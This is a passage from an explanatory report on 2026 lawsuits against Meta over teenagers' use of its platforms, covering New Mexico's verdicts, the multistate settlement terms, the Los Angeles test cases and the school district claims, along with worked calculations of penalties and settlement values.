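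Whoever loses can ask the California Supreme Court to hear the case, and then the US Supreme Court, which has the final say on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Neither court has to hear it.

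## New Mexico's case against Meta

On 24 March 2026, the day before Kaley's verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023. In his complaint, he called Meta's platforms a "breeding ground" for child predators and accused the company of misleading users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

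Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case in two. The jury heard the consumer protection claims in February and March. In May, the judge sat without a jury to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance. He ruled in August that it had, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million and change how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers in the state.

### What a state has to prove

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act prohibits misleading statements about goods and services, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. The act also prohibits "unconscionable" practices, which in this case meant taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience.

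Suppose a kettle maker advertises its latches as unbreakable although its own tests show them snapping. A woman who sues for negligence has to prove that a bad latch burned her, while the state only has to prove that the advert misled people. If 1,000 people bought the kettle because of the advert, the maker could owe $5 million even if nobody got hurt.

Torrez therefore didn't need a plaintiff like Kaley, and Meta couldn't use its main argument from Los Angeles, that a girl's family explained her illness. But the law punishes the company without compensating anyone, so the teenagers whom Meta misled get none of the $375 million directly. Torrez said the state constitution reserves these penalties for school construction and other capital projects (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

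The state also tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over Meta's own statements and design. *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing for legislators, says the complaint "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher".

### Decoy accounts and internal tests

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that investigators from Torrez's office set up fake Facebook and Instagram profiles posing as children. Decoy profiles can show whether adults are able to find and contact children and whether Meta's systems stop them, but not how often this happens to real children, because investigators decide how the profiles look and behave. This limitation matters less in a case about misleading statements, because if a company tells parents that its app is safe for children, opening a child's account is a reasonable way to check.

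Meta's own research was probably more damaging. Judge Biedscheid's August ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), quotes a June 2019 document about inappropriate contact with children on Instagram: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". Groomers are adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse them. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that People You May Know, which suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the adult-child connections that broke Meta's rules.

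The 26% is hard to interpret without knowing how many teenagers Instagram recommended to ordinary adults. But Meta could see without that comparison that it shouldn't recommend any teenagers to groomers. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director who also testified for Kaley, told the New Mexico jury that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", and that this included men interested in little girls.

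Meta's lawyers said the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful content, PBS reported. Meta publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules, but to find them in the app, a user had to open a menu, then the help page, then the community guidelines. An expert for the state testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems by its own standards, not how many teenagers encounter them. Judge Biedscheid later found these disclosures inadequate.

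### How the jury counted 75,000 violations

The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known. No one had a list of those teenagers, so the jurors had to estimate. They settled on 37,500 violations under each of two provisions of the act, and chose the maximum fine for every one:

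37,500 × 2 provisions × $5,000 = $375 million

A juror told the *Santa Fe New Mexican* that the number reflected how many teenagers the panel thought Meta might have affected, according to Quartz. The state had wanted the jury to use 208,000, which it said was Meta's own count of monthly teenage users. Applied to two provisions, that count would have come to $2.08 billion.

The state's figure was almost certainly too high. Only about 155,000 of New Mexico's 2.1 million people are aged 12 to 17, if teenagers make up the same share of the population there as they do nationally. Meta's count must include something else, such as second accounts or people who gave false ages. The state's figure also assumes that every teenage user would have stayed away if Meta had been honest, which is implausible. The jury's figure is more believable, though 20,000 or 60,000 would have been about as easy to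 defend.

The instruction required jurors to find a causal link between the missing information and teenagers' decisions to use the apps, but not between using the apps and anyone's depression. Kaley's jury, by contrast, had to find that Meta's conduct had harmed her.

### Facebook and Instagram as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. New Mexico's courts have applied this to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater and a junkyard whose smoke would have spread through the town's air. In 1940, the state's Supreme Court said that an unskilled person practising medicine could be a public nuisance. That case helped the state because it shows that a nuisance in New Mexico does not have to involve land.

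Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a judge could order the factory to stop its emissions and clean up, but couldn't close it, interfere with what it made, or charge it for illnesses it hadn't caused. Judge Biedscheid agreed, but he used the comparison against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and adverts as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. He found that these harms had spread to public schools, hospitals and the police.

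Meta sends reports of suspected child exploitation, called CyberTips, to a national clearinghouse that works with law enforcement. If nobody at Meta has looked at the material, New Mexico's investigators need a warrant to view it. The commander of the state's internet crimes unit testified that about 75% of Meta's reports required a warrant for this reason, a higher rate than for any other platform, and that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". Such reports burden the police whether or not social media makes teenagers depressed.

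The mental health evidence was more doubtful. Zachary Ward, an expert in health modelling, estimated that one in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they wouldn't have had without social media. He based this on a review of the research and a 2023 state survey, adjusted for other risk factors the survey recorded. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the small benefits Allcott and colleagues found when adults left Facebook or Instagram, although teenagers may be more sensitive than adults.

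Three of Meta's experts testified that studies hadn't definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. Judge Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including testimony from people who treat children. His approach is reasonable for a civil case, but it doesn't settle the scientific dispute.

Ward's figures also covered social media in general. The judge acknowledged that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and one of the state's own witnesses had named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion. He still held Meta responsible because it had substantially contributed to the nuisance, and school staff had said Instagram caused them the most trouble. Kaley benefited from a similar rule that a company can't escape liability just because other causes exist.

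### What the state wanted and what it got

The state asked for $953 million for public education and behavioural health care, according to *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026). One of its experts had proposed a 15-year programme, but Judge Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer plan would treat harm that doesn't exist yet. He also refused to include funding for new clinics and reduced the total to reflect Meta's market share. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

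He then went through the changes the state wanted Meta to make.

| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Notifications | None for under-18s from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to |
| Like counts | Off by default for under-18s, unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time limit | 90 hours a month for under-18s across Facebook and Instagram |
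| Contact with adults | Adults can't message under-18s they aren't connected to, and Meta can't recommend those children's accounts to them |
| AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s |
| Information | Regular screens on both apps about risks and safety tools |
| Infinite scroll, autoplay and ranking algorithms | No changes |
| Independent monitor | Refused; Meta must report to the court twice a year |

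The time limit works out to three hours a day. The American children in Nagata and colleagues' study averaged 73 minutes a day on social media when they were about 12 or 13, so most young teenagers would probably never reach the limit. It would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, according to Meta's data. Those teenagers could still switch to TikTok when their hours ran out.

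Infinite scroll and autoplay were central to Kaley's case, and Judge Biedscheid agreed that they helped make the apps hard to stop using. He declined to order changes to them because doing so might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, even though he had ruled that Section 230 didn't block the nuisance claim. He also thought it would be unfair to restrict Meta while its rivals kept the same features. An award of damages, like Kaley's, lets a company decide whether to change its product, whereas ordering these changes would have required the judge to redesign the feed himself.

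Meta and New Mexico argued most fiercely over age checks. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported that Meta said in April it would have to withdraw from the state if the court made it verify ages. Torrez replied that Meta had the technology but refused to put children first. The judge concluded that federal privacy law limits what Meta can collect from children under 13, and noted that 13-year-olds seldom have identification. He mostly adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". They include asking users for proof of age when Meta's software predicts that they are under 13, and deleting their accounts if they don't provide it within 30 days.

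Torrez's office, the New Mexico Department of Justice, described this as "more rigorous age verification" in its announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*. That somewhat overstates the ruling, and the same announcement called for a state law to require age verification.

### Meta's planned appeal

Meta said it would appeal both the jury verdict and the August ruling. The ordered changes apply only in New Mexico, and PBS (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for making them. The five-year period began when the judge entered his order, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond. Teenagers in the state could therefore wait years for some of the protections, although Meta has agreed to similar limits on notifications in its settlement with most other states.

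The $567 million fund may be the weakest part of the ruling. New Mexico's nuisance statute lets a court order a company to abate, or clean up, a nuisance, but doesn't provide for damages. IAPP, a privacy association, compared the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup. Judge Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case that created such a fund, so he relied partly on a 2017 California decision against companies that promoted lead paint.

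Meta can argue that removing lead paint prevents future poisonings, whereas treating depressed teenagers does not make Instagram safer, so the $420 million for treatment is really damages. The state has a good counterargument in a 2025 federal appeals ruling, which held that West Virginia law allows a court to make a company pay to repair the harm a nuisance has done to the public.

### The separate $25 billion privacy case

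New Mexico won a much larger judgment against Meta on 21 October 2026, in a different lawsuit that was not about child safety. The state had sued in 2021, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook users. A jury found that Meta and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements on subjects such as privacy, hate speech and misinformation. Judge Francis Mathew then ordered the company to pay $25 billion (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, Reuters). This penalty is separate from the $942 million that Meta owes under Judge Biedscheid's rulings and the March verdict.

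Both juries applied the Unfair Practices Act, with the same $5,000 maximum, but counted violations differently. In the privacy case, jurors multiplied the misleading statements by their potential audience in the state and reached almost 43.9 million violations. The maximum penalty would have been about $219.5 billion, but Judge Mathew reduced the amount to roughly $570 per violation. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Reuters that the count was the judgment's most vulnerable point because the state hadn't proved that particular people saw the statements or relied on them. That objection applies less to the child safety verdict, since its jurors had to estimate how many teenagers had used the apps because of what Meta left out.

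Meta said it was confident of winning an appeal in the privacy case too. It has set aside money for the penalty but hasn't disclosed how much (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*).

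## The states' federal trial and Meta's settlement

Meta's biggest trial over children's use of its apps began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. A group of states had sued the company on 24 October 2023, and their case became part of the federal litigation before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, according to PPC Land (2026). By the trial, 29 states were suing together. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, as a test for the other states. Their trial was expected to last into October, but Meta settled eight days after it began.

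### What the states accused Meta of

*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the states' claims into three groups, two of which rested on consumer protection law. In those two, the states said that Meta had deceived people about the risks of its platforms and had acted unfairly by using features that "induce compulsive use" in minors. As in New Mexico, the states could win these claims without proving that Instagram had made any particular girl ill.

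The other claim was that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, forbids this if a service is aimed at children or the company knows that a user is under 13. Meta could answer that it bans children under 13, but the states could point to its own 2015 estimate, which Kaley's lawyers also used, that more than four million of them were on Instagram. Still, Meta could have known that millions of children were using the app without knowing which accounts were theirs.

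### How the possible penalties reached $1.4 trillion

As in New Mexico, the possible total in fines depended mostly on how a court would count violations. Mekelburg (2026) reported in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* that the fines went as high as $20,000 per violation. Meta calculated that it could owe up to $1.4 trillion, close to the company's entire value. Megan O'Neill, a lawyer for California, told the court that the figure was nearer $193 billion and suggested that Meta had chosen the highest theoretical amount for "shock value".

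If every violation cost $20,000, the two totals would imply these counts:

$1.4 trillion ÷ $20,000 = 70 million violations

$193 billion ÷ $20,000 = 9.65 million violations

The United States has about 25 million people aged 12 to 17, so reaching 70 million violations would mean counting several for each teenager or adding up many years of users. Smaller fines would require a higher count. A defendant also has a reason to quote an enormous figure, because it makes the claim look absurd.

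If Meta had lost, it might have paid far less than even $193 billion. In New Mexico's privacy case two months later, the judge imposed only about 11% of the maximum penalty.

### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta announced the settlement on 26 August. Some reports valued it at $17 billion and others at $18 billion because there were two agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explained that the main one covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, and that Texas made its own deal.

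| Part of the deal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments under the main agreement | About $11.8 billion |
| Further payments if rival platforms accept similar terms | About $5.3 billion |
| Texas | More than $1 billion |
| Maximum | About $18 billion |

Meta will make its payments under the main agreement over ten years. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Much of that is earmarked for preventing or repairing harm that social media does to young people, but the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend it. Only Florida and New Mexico joined neither agreement. New Mexico had won its own order against Meta 20 days earlier.

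Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, but it accepted a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge makes into a court order. The states can therefore go back to court if Meta breaks it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Announcements that call the settlement "proposed" are therefore out of date.

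The deal ended only the attorneys general's claims. Families and school districts can carry on with theirs.

### What changes for teenagers

The table sets the main terms beside the features and failures that Kaley's lawyers attacked. The terms apply to users under 18.

| Kaley's complaint | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | No ban; "productive pause" prompts to discourage excessive use |
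| Autoplay | No change in California's published list |
| Ranking posts for engagement | An optional chronological feed that isn't personalised |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm on school days |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a supervising parent decides otherwise |
| Beauty filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Children under 13 | Better detection and removal |
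| Hidden second accounts | Measures to identify suspected secondary accounts |
| Failure to warn | A ban on misleading statements about safety features |

Meta also agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and to lock them out between midnight and 6 am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta has to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

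PPC Land reported that the deadlines run from 27 August 2026. Meta has a year from then to start telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart to a required level of accuracy. Its obligations expire after ten years.

The rule on filters revives the makeup standard that Meta had struggled to define, according to Adam Mosseri's testimony. The rule, as quoted by Calvert, bans filters whose effect on a face "cannot be achieved without cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup techniques", so Meta will still have to decide what counts as extreme makeup.

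The chronological feed could be a large change, since adults spent less time on both apps when Guess and colleagues switched them to one. But teenagers will have to find the setting and turn it on themselves, and few people have used Meta's optional tools in the past.

The daily limit is more promising because it is on from the start. Like New Mexico's three-hour limit, it will mainly affect heavy users, who can still switch to TikTok.

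The overnight rules would have helped Kaley in the years when she used Instagram late at night and checked notifications at school. They would not have helped her at nine unless Meta had worked out that she was a child, so protection for the youngest users depends almost entirely on the age checks.

The settlement leaves infinite scroll and autoplay, two of the features at the centre of her case, largely unchanged. One likely reason is that Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred families' design claims over both, which would have weakened the states' bargaining position.

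California's list doesn't include a general warning about the apps' risks, either. An order not to mislead people is narrower than a requirement to warn them, since Meta could obey it by saying nothing.

### The terms that depend on YouTube and TikTok

According to Calvert, Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, overnight blocks and age checks, and each pay about $5.3 billion as well. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) includes Snap among the rivals that have to take part, but Meta addressed its open letter only to Google and TikTok.

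Rivals can commit themselves by settling with the states or by complying voluntarily in a way that someone can verify. A law that imposes equivalent duties on them also counts. If the condition is met, Meta's own rules for teenagers become stricter:

| | Now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

Under the current terms, Meta is the only one of these companies that has to send teenagers away after two hours. That may explain why it would want to pay $5.3 billion more and have teenagers spend less time on its apps. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Instagram, all the time they saved went to other apps. Meta (2026) argued that the protections will work properly only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. That is probably true, and their adoption would also be good for Meta's business.

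The arrangement depends on the whole industry having joined, so a new app could undo it. The app would have to work like the existing platforms and have at least five million teenage users who spent 30 minutes a day on it over four consecutive months.

The states also have a financial reason to pursue the other companies, because Google, TikTok and Meta would together add about $16 billion. Offering TikTok a cheap deal would be hard, because a state that settles comparable claims with a rival on better terms has to give Meta the same treatment. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, the other states get them within 30 days.

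Calvert thinks the companies may prefer paying to being sued, but told Bansal and Hendrix that the companies might object to the design changes or the price.

### Who checks that Meta complies

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general's offices will choose an independent auditor. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

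Jeff Allen, chief research officer at the nonprofit Integrity Institute, welcomed the outside check but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents will have to trust the attorneys general to complain if the results are bad.

Independent checks matter because several of Meta's earlier safety tools disappointed researchers. PBS reported that the Cybersafety Research Center recently audited dozens of tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short. Teenagers can swipe away Meta's existing reminder to take a break, for example. Yaël Eisenstat, the centre's policy director, called the settlement monumental but said it was too early to tell whether all the changes would happen.

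Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who had testified for Kaley and New Mexico, also gave evidence in Oakland. He wanted the deal to require results, with someone other than Meta measuring how much harm young people experience. Meta could turn off every notification on schedule, and teenagers could still be just as unhappy.

### What part the March verdict played

Kaley's verdict probably made Meta more willing to settle, but the evidence is circumstantial. The verdict came five months before the settlement and showed that jurors could read Meta's emails, hear Mark Zuckerberg explain them, and decide that the company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. According to TechRadar, Zuckerberg was apparently only hours from testifying before another jury, in the states' case, when the deal ended the trial.

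But the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the joint motion that PPC Land describes. They must have started at least a year and a half before Kaley's jury reached its verdict, so the verdict can't be why Meta began negotiating. The terms cover many of the features that Kaley complained about, but that is weak evidence that the verdict shaped them, because the states had been suing over Meta's designs since 2023.

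The New Mexico verdict came a day before Kaley's and was a better guide to what the states might win, because it rested on a consumer protection law, as the states' claims did. The $375 million penalty was about 90 times Meta's share of Kaley's damages. Less than three weeks before the settlement, the New Mexico judge added $567 million, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the largest penalty yet in these legal battles.

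Meta was under other pressure. The Ninth Circuit had just refused to hear its early appeal on Section 230. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the evidence emerging in Oakland and pending legislation in California. Meta was also already tightening its settings. Before the states' trial, Gizmodo reported that Instagram was testing ways to stop teenagers from seeing too many posts at once about subjects such as nutrition and weightlifting.

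Meta would have had good reason to settle a $193 billion claim even if Kaley had lost. Her win probably affected the timing and amount of the settlement more than Meta's decision to settle.

### Those who found the deal too weak

A headline in Fortune (2026) criticized the settlement's size, calling it a 1% tax. Meta will pay $18 billion over ten years, and $1.8 billion a year is about 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Newsday, 2026). Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day. Many people compared the settlement to the one in 1998, in which tobacco companies agreed to pay $206 billion.

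Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, criticised the deal for leaving infinite scroll alone. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said it relied too much on parents when the companies should design safe products. Her complaint is fair about the ranking algorithm, which stays on unless a teenager opts out, but less fair about the time limit and the overnight block, which stay in place if parents do nothing. Those defaults improve on tools that families had to find for themselves.

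Teenagers will also look for ways around the rules. An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) doubted that Meta could stop a determined teenager from opening another account.

Some families were more positive. Lori Schott, whose daughter Annalee died by suicide at 18, told CNN that she welcomed the changes to filters and likes (Egypt Independent, 2026). She is still suing Meta herself.

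### Those who feared for speech and privacy

The opposite criticism is that the states used a lawsuit to get rules they couldn't have passed as laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, described the settlement as a framework that lawmakers had long wanted "but could not require". For example, less than a year after the Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on like counts, Meta agreed to hide them from teenagers in 47 states.

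A company can give up its own right to show like counts, so this isn't necessarily illegal. Agreeing to a rule doesn't show that a court or legislature could have imposed it, so Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, the children's advocacy group, went too far when she said that Meta had admitted its design "can be regulated by law enforcers". Meta agreed to these rules, but the 16-year-olds who can't post after midnight didn't, and neither did TikTok or YouTube. Calvert reports that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta used a settlement to shape the rules for its competitors.

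The privacy objection concerns adults too. To find teenagers who claim to be 25, Meta has to estimate the ages of people who really are 25. Suppose it checks 100 million adults and wrongly classes 2% of them as teenagers. Two million adults would then face a two-hour limit unless they could prove their age, perhaps by handing over a passport or a scan of their face. That would be worst for people who use their accounts anonymously. Meta could make fewer of these mistakes by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it would then miss more children.

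## The test cases that followed in Los Angeles and the school districts' suits

Meta's settlement with the states left thousands of private lawsuits unresolved. Kaley's verdict still affects those cases, though another Los Angeles jury could hear the same evidence about infinite scroll and find for Instagram.

### How one verdict affects other cases

Other plaintiffs can use much of the same evidence. The emails about beauty filters and underage users are now public, and lawyers for other families know how Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri explained them under oath. Meta's lawyers stressed Kaley's troubled home and still lost, so they may want a different approach against a plaintiff with a similar history.

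A verdict also changes what each side thinks a case is worth. Suppose a girl's family and a company agree that a jury would award her $1 million if she won, and that a trial would cost each side $100,000. The company thinks she has a 20% chance of winning, so it expects a trial to cost it $300,000 on average, including its own lawyers, and won't pay more than that to settle. Her family thinks she has a 60% chance, so they expect $500,000 from a trial after costs and won't accept less, which means the two sides can't make a deal.

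Then another jury finds for a girl with a similar history, and the company raises its estimate to 45%, though nothing about the first girl's case has changed. The company would now pay up to $550,000, so the two sides can settle for anything between $500,000 and $550,000.

### Multiplying $6 million by the number of claims

The obvious way to estimate what the companies owe everyone is to multiply Kaley's award by the number of claims:

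$6 million × 1,600 claims = $9.6 billion

$6 million × 10,000 claims = $60 billion

The 1,600 covers California, and the 10,000 is a rough national figure. Even with perfect counts, though, the results would mean very little.

The California count included over 250 school districts, which want money for expenses such as counsellors rather than for harm to a child. Half of Kaley's award was punitive damages, which depend on a finding of malice that another jury might not make. Kaley also wasn't a typical plaintiff, since she had started unusually young and had years of therapy records. A boy who slept badly for two years would presumably get less if he won, and some plaintiffs will lose. Appeals courts may also reduce or overturn awards, including Kaley's.

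The table shows what happens to the $9.6 billion under some invented but fairly moderate assumptions, each added to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Successful claims | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets what Kaley got | 1,600 | $6 million | $9.6 billion |
| 40% of plaintiffs win | 640 | $6 million | $3.84 billion |
| The average award is $2 million | 640 | $2 million | $1.28 billion |
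| Appeals reduce awards by a quarter | 640 | $1.5 million | $0.96 billion |

The total falls by 90%. It could also be too low, because a jury might award far more to parents whose child had died, and because Kaley's $6 million leaves out whatever Snap and TikTok paid her. Several more verdicts would help show which assumptions are right.

### The next Los Angeles cases

Of the first three Los Angeles test cases, only Kaley's reached a jury. The next two teenagers the court picked for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

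R.K.C., a 15-year-old boy from Florida who had started using social media at eight, brought one of the test cases. He blamed the apps for sleep deprivation and suicidal thoughts, among other problems. YouTube settled with him in June, according to Interaksyon's *Google’s YouTube settles case over social media harm to children* (2026). TikTok settled a week later, according to the Daily Journal's *TikTok settles 2nd social media bellwether case weeks before trial* (2026). Snap then settled too, which left Meta as the only defendant facing a jury on 27 July.

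On 22 July, R.K.C. dropped his case against Meta too, which cancelled the trial, Jones reported. Meta said that it had paid him nothing and that his claims "never held up", according to KEYT. His lawyers presented the litigation as a victory for holding social media companies accountable.

This was a good result for Meta, four months after it had lost to Kaley. But R.K.C. already had settlements from three companies, and a trial against Meta would have meant weeks of questions about his mental health. He may have decided the settlements were enough, or his lawyers may have thought his evidence against Instagram was weak.

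The next trial was meant to put two plaintiffs before one jury. S.J. was a 16-year-old girl from Illinois and K.D.B. was an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine, and that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had made their use compulsive. They blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

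Before the autumn trials, the two sides disagreed over how much jurors should hear about the teenagers' families, including alleged domestic violence, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Lawyers argued over the same question in Kaley's case, and it will probably recur. Evidence of violence at home gives jurors another explanation for a girl's depression, but it could also make them more sympathetic to her.

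TikTok and YouTube settled with both plaintiffs before the trial. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection began on Wednesday 28 October, and with K.D.B. that Friday. Judge Kuhl and the lawyers then had to agree on a new description of the case to read to prospective jurors, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). On Monday 2 November, Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

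By early November, none of the companies had announced a general settlement with families, and a third group of Los Angeles test plaintiffs was still to come. In the federal litigation, the court had picked 11 test cases, brought by six school districts and five individuals, according to the law firm Benesch (2026).

### Breathitt County's $27 million

A small rural school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, brought the first federal test case to come up for trial. It argued that the companies had designed their platforms to foster compulsive use, that students' health had suffered, and that its schools had to deal with the consequences. It wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to help with mental health and learning problems, according to Fortune (2026).

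Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had scheduled a jury trial for 15 June 2026. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled in May, and Meta settled on 21 May. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but reporters could request the school district's records because it is a public body. *Social media companies paid school district $27 million* (Dinzeo and Yuan, 2026) put the total at $27,010,000. Reuters (2026) gave the amount from each company, so this is the only row in the following table with amounts for all four settlements.

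| Plaintiff | Snap | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley | Settled | Settled | $1.8 million verdict, on appeal | $4.2 million verdict, on appeal |
| Breathitt County | $8 million | $8 million | $2.01 million | $9 million |
| R.K.C. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Dropped, with no payment according to Meta |
| S.J. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| K.D.B. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |

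The settlements weren't proportional to the companies' size. Snap is much smaller than Meta but paid almost as much, while Google paid about a quarter of what Snap did. YouTube also agreed to train Breathitt's teachers to make better use of its videos in class, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), although the suit was over children watching too much YouTube.

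Breathitt got $27 million, which was less than half of what it wanted but 8% more than its annual budget of $25 million. The district's lawyers said they would concentrate on the remaining 1,200 school districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). If each of those got the same amount, the companies would pay $32.4 billion.

This total is no more reliable than the one based on Kaley's award. Los Angeles Unified, one of the California districts named in *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits* (Sanganeria, 2026), has hundreds of thousands of students, so it would be unlikely to accept the same sum as a small rural district. But a payment in proportion to its budget would be implausibly large, because the district spends roughly $18 billion a year, and 108% of that is more than Meta agreed to pay nearly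 every state in the country.

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the companies' theoretical liability at almost $400 billion, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). There is little evidence to check that estimate against. Breathitt is the only district whose claim has a known price, and the companies had a special reason to pay it because its trial would have been the first in the federal litigation.

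### What the confidential settlements reveal

A settlement shows that both sides preferred its terms to a trial, but it is hard to learn much more without knowing the amount. A company might pay $20,000 to end a claim it thinks is worthless, because a trial would cost far more, or $5 million to end a claim it expects to lose. If the settlement is confidential, the public cannot tell which happened.

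A large settlement in a test case may be an especially poor guide to what an ordinary plaintiff could get, because losing the case could make thousands of other claims more expensive to settle. Suppose a company thinks that a defeat would add an average of $10,000 to the cost of settling each of 3,000 other cases, or $30 million in total. If it has an even chance of losing, it could sensibly pay $15 million more than the plaintiff's own claim is worth to settle the test case.

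Plaintiffs also have reasons to settle. Kaley had to answer questions in public about her family, and months after winning she was still waiting for the appeal. A 16-year-old with a good case might prefer to take a smaller sum now and avoid cross-examination.

If Meta really paid R.K.C. nothing, it doesn't pay every test plaintiff to end the case, so it probably settled later with S.J. and K.D.B. because it saw a real risk in their claims. That is far from proof that they would have won. Meta had also just settled with the states and may just have wanted to keep its executives out of another courtroom.

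The settlements don't establish that autoplay harmed anyone or that Section 230 allows these claims, so other plaintiffs can't cite them as precedent. They also make future verdicts harder to interpret. If the companies settle with the plaintiffs who have the best evidence and fight the others in court, they will win a larger share of trials than if they fought every case.

### Why California's courts turned the school districts away

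Breathitt sued in federal court. School districts that filed in California state courts have done much worse, because judges there ruled that the law doesn't let them sue over these losses.

Four districts were test plaintiffs in the state litigation: San Diego Unified in California, Brevard County in Florida, West Warwick in Rhode Island and Vancouver in Washington. They wanted compensation for the cost of mental health services, discipline, rewritten lesson plans and sleeves that block students' phones. Judge Kuhl dismissed their claims in June 2024 and explained her reasons in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Opinion and Order* (2024).

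She had already allowed children's negligence claims to proceed, and she accepted for the sake of argument that the platforms had harmed students. But she objected that the students were the direct victims and the districts had suffered only a "ripple effect". Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage usually can't sue for negligence.

Suppose the woman scalded by the faulty kettle is a teacher, and her school pays a substitute for six weeks while her hand heals. She can sue the kettle maker over her burns, but the school normally can't claim the substitute's wages, even though the same bad latch caused that expense and the maker could have predicted that an injured customer might miss work.

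Without the rule, liability would have no obvious limit, though the rule can seem unfair to the school. A tutoring company might claim for bookings it lost because the teacher couldn't recommend it, and the café where she usually bought lunch could claim for six weeks of lost sales. Judge Kuhl quoted a 1931 warning about "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

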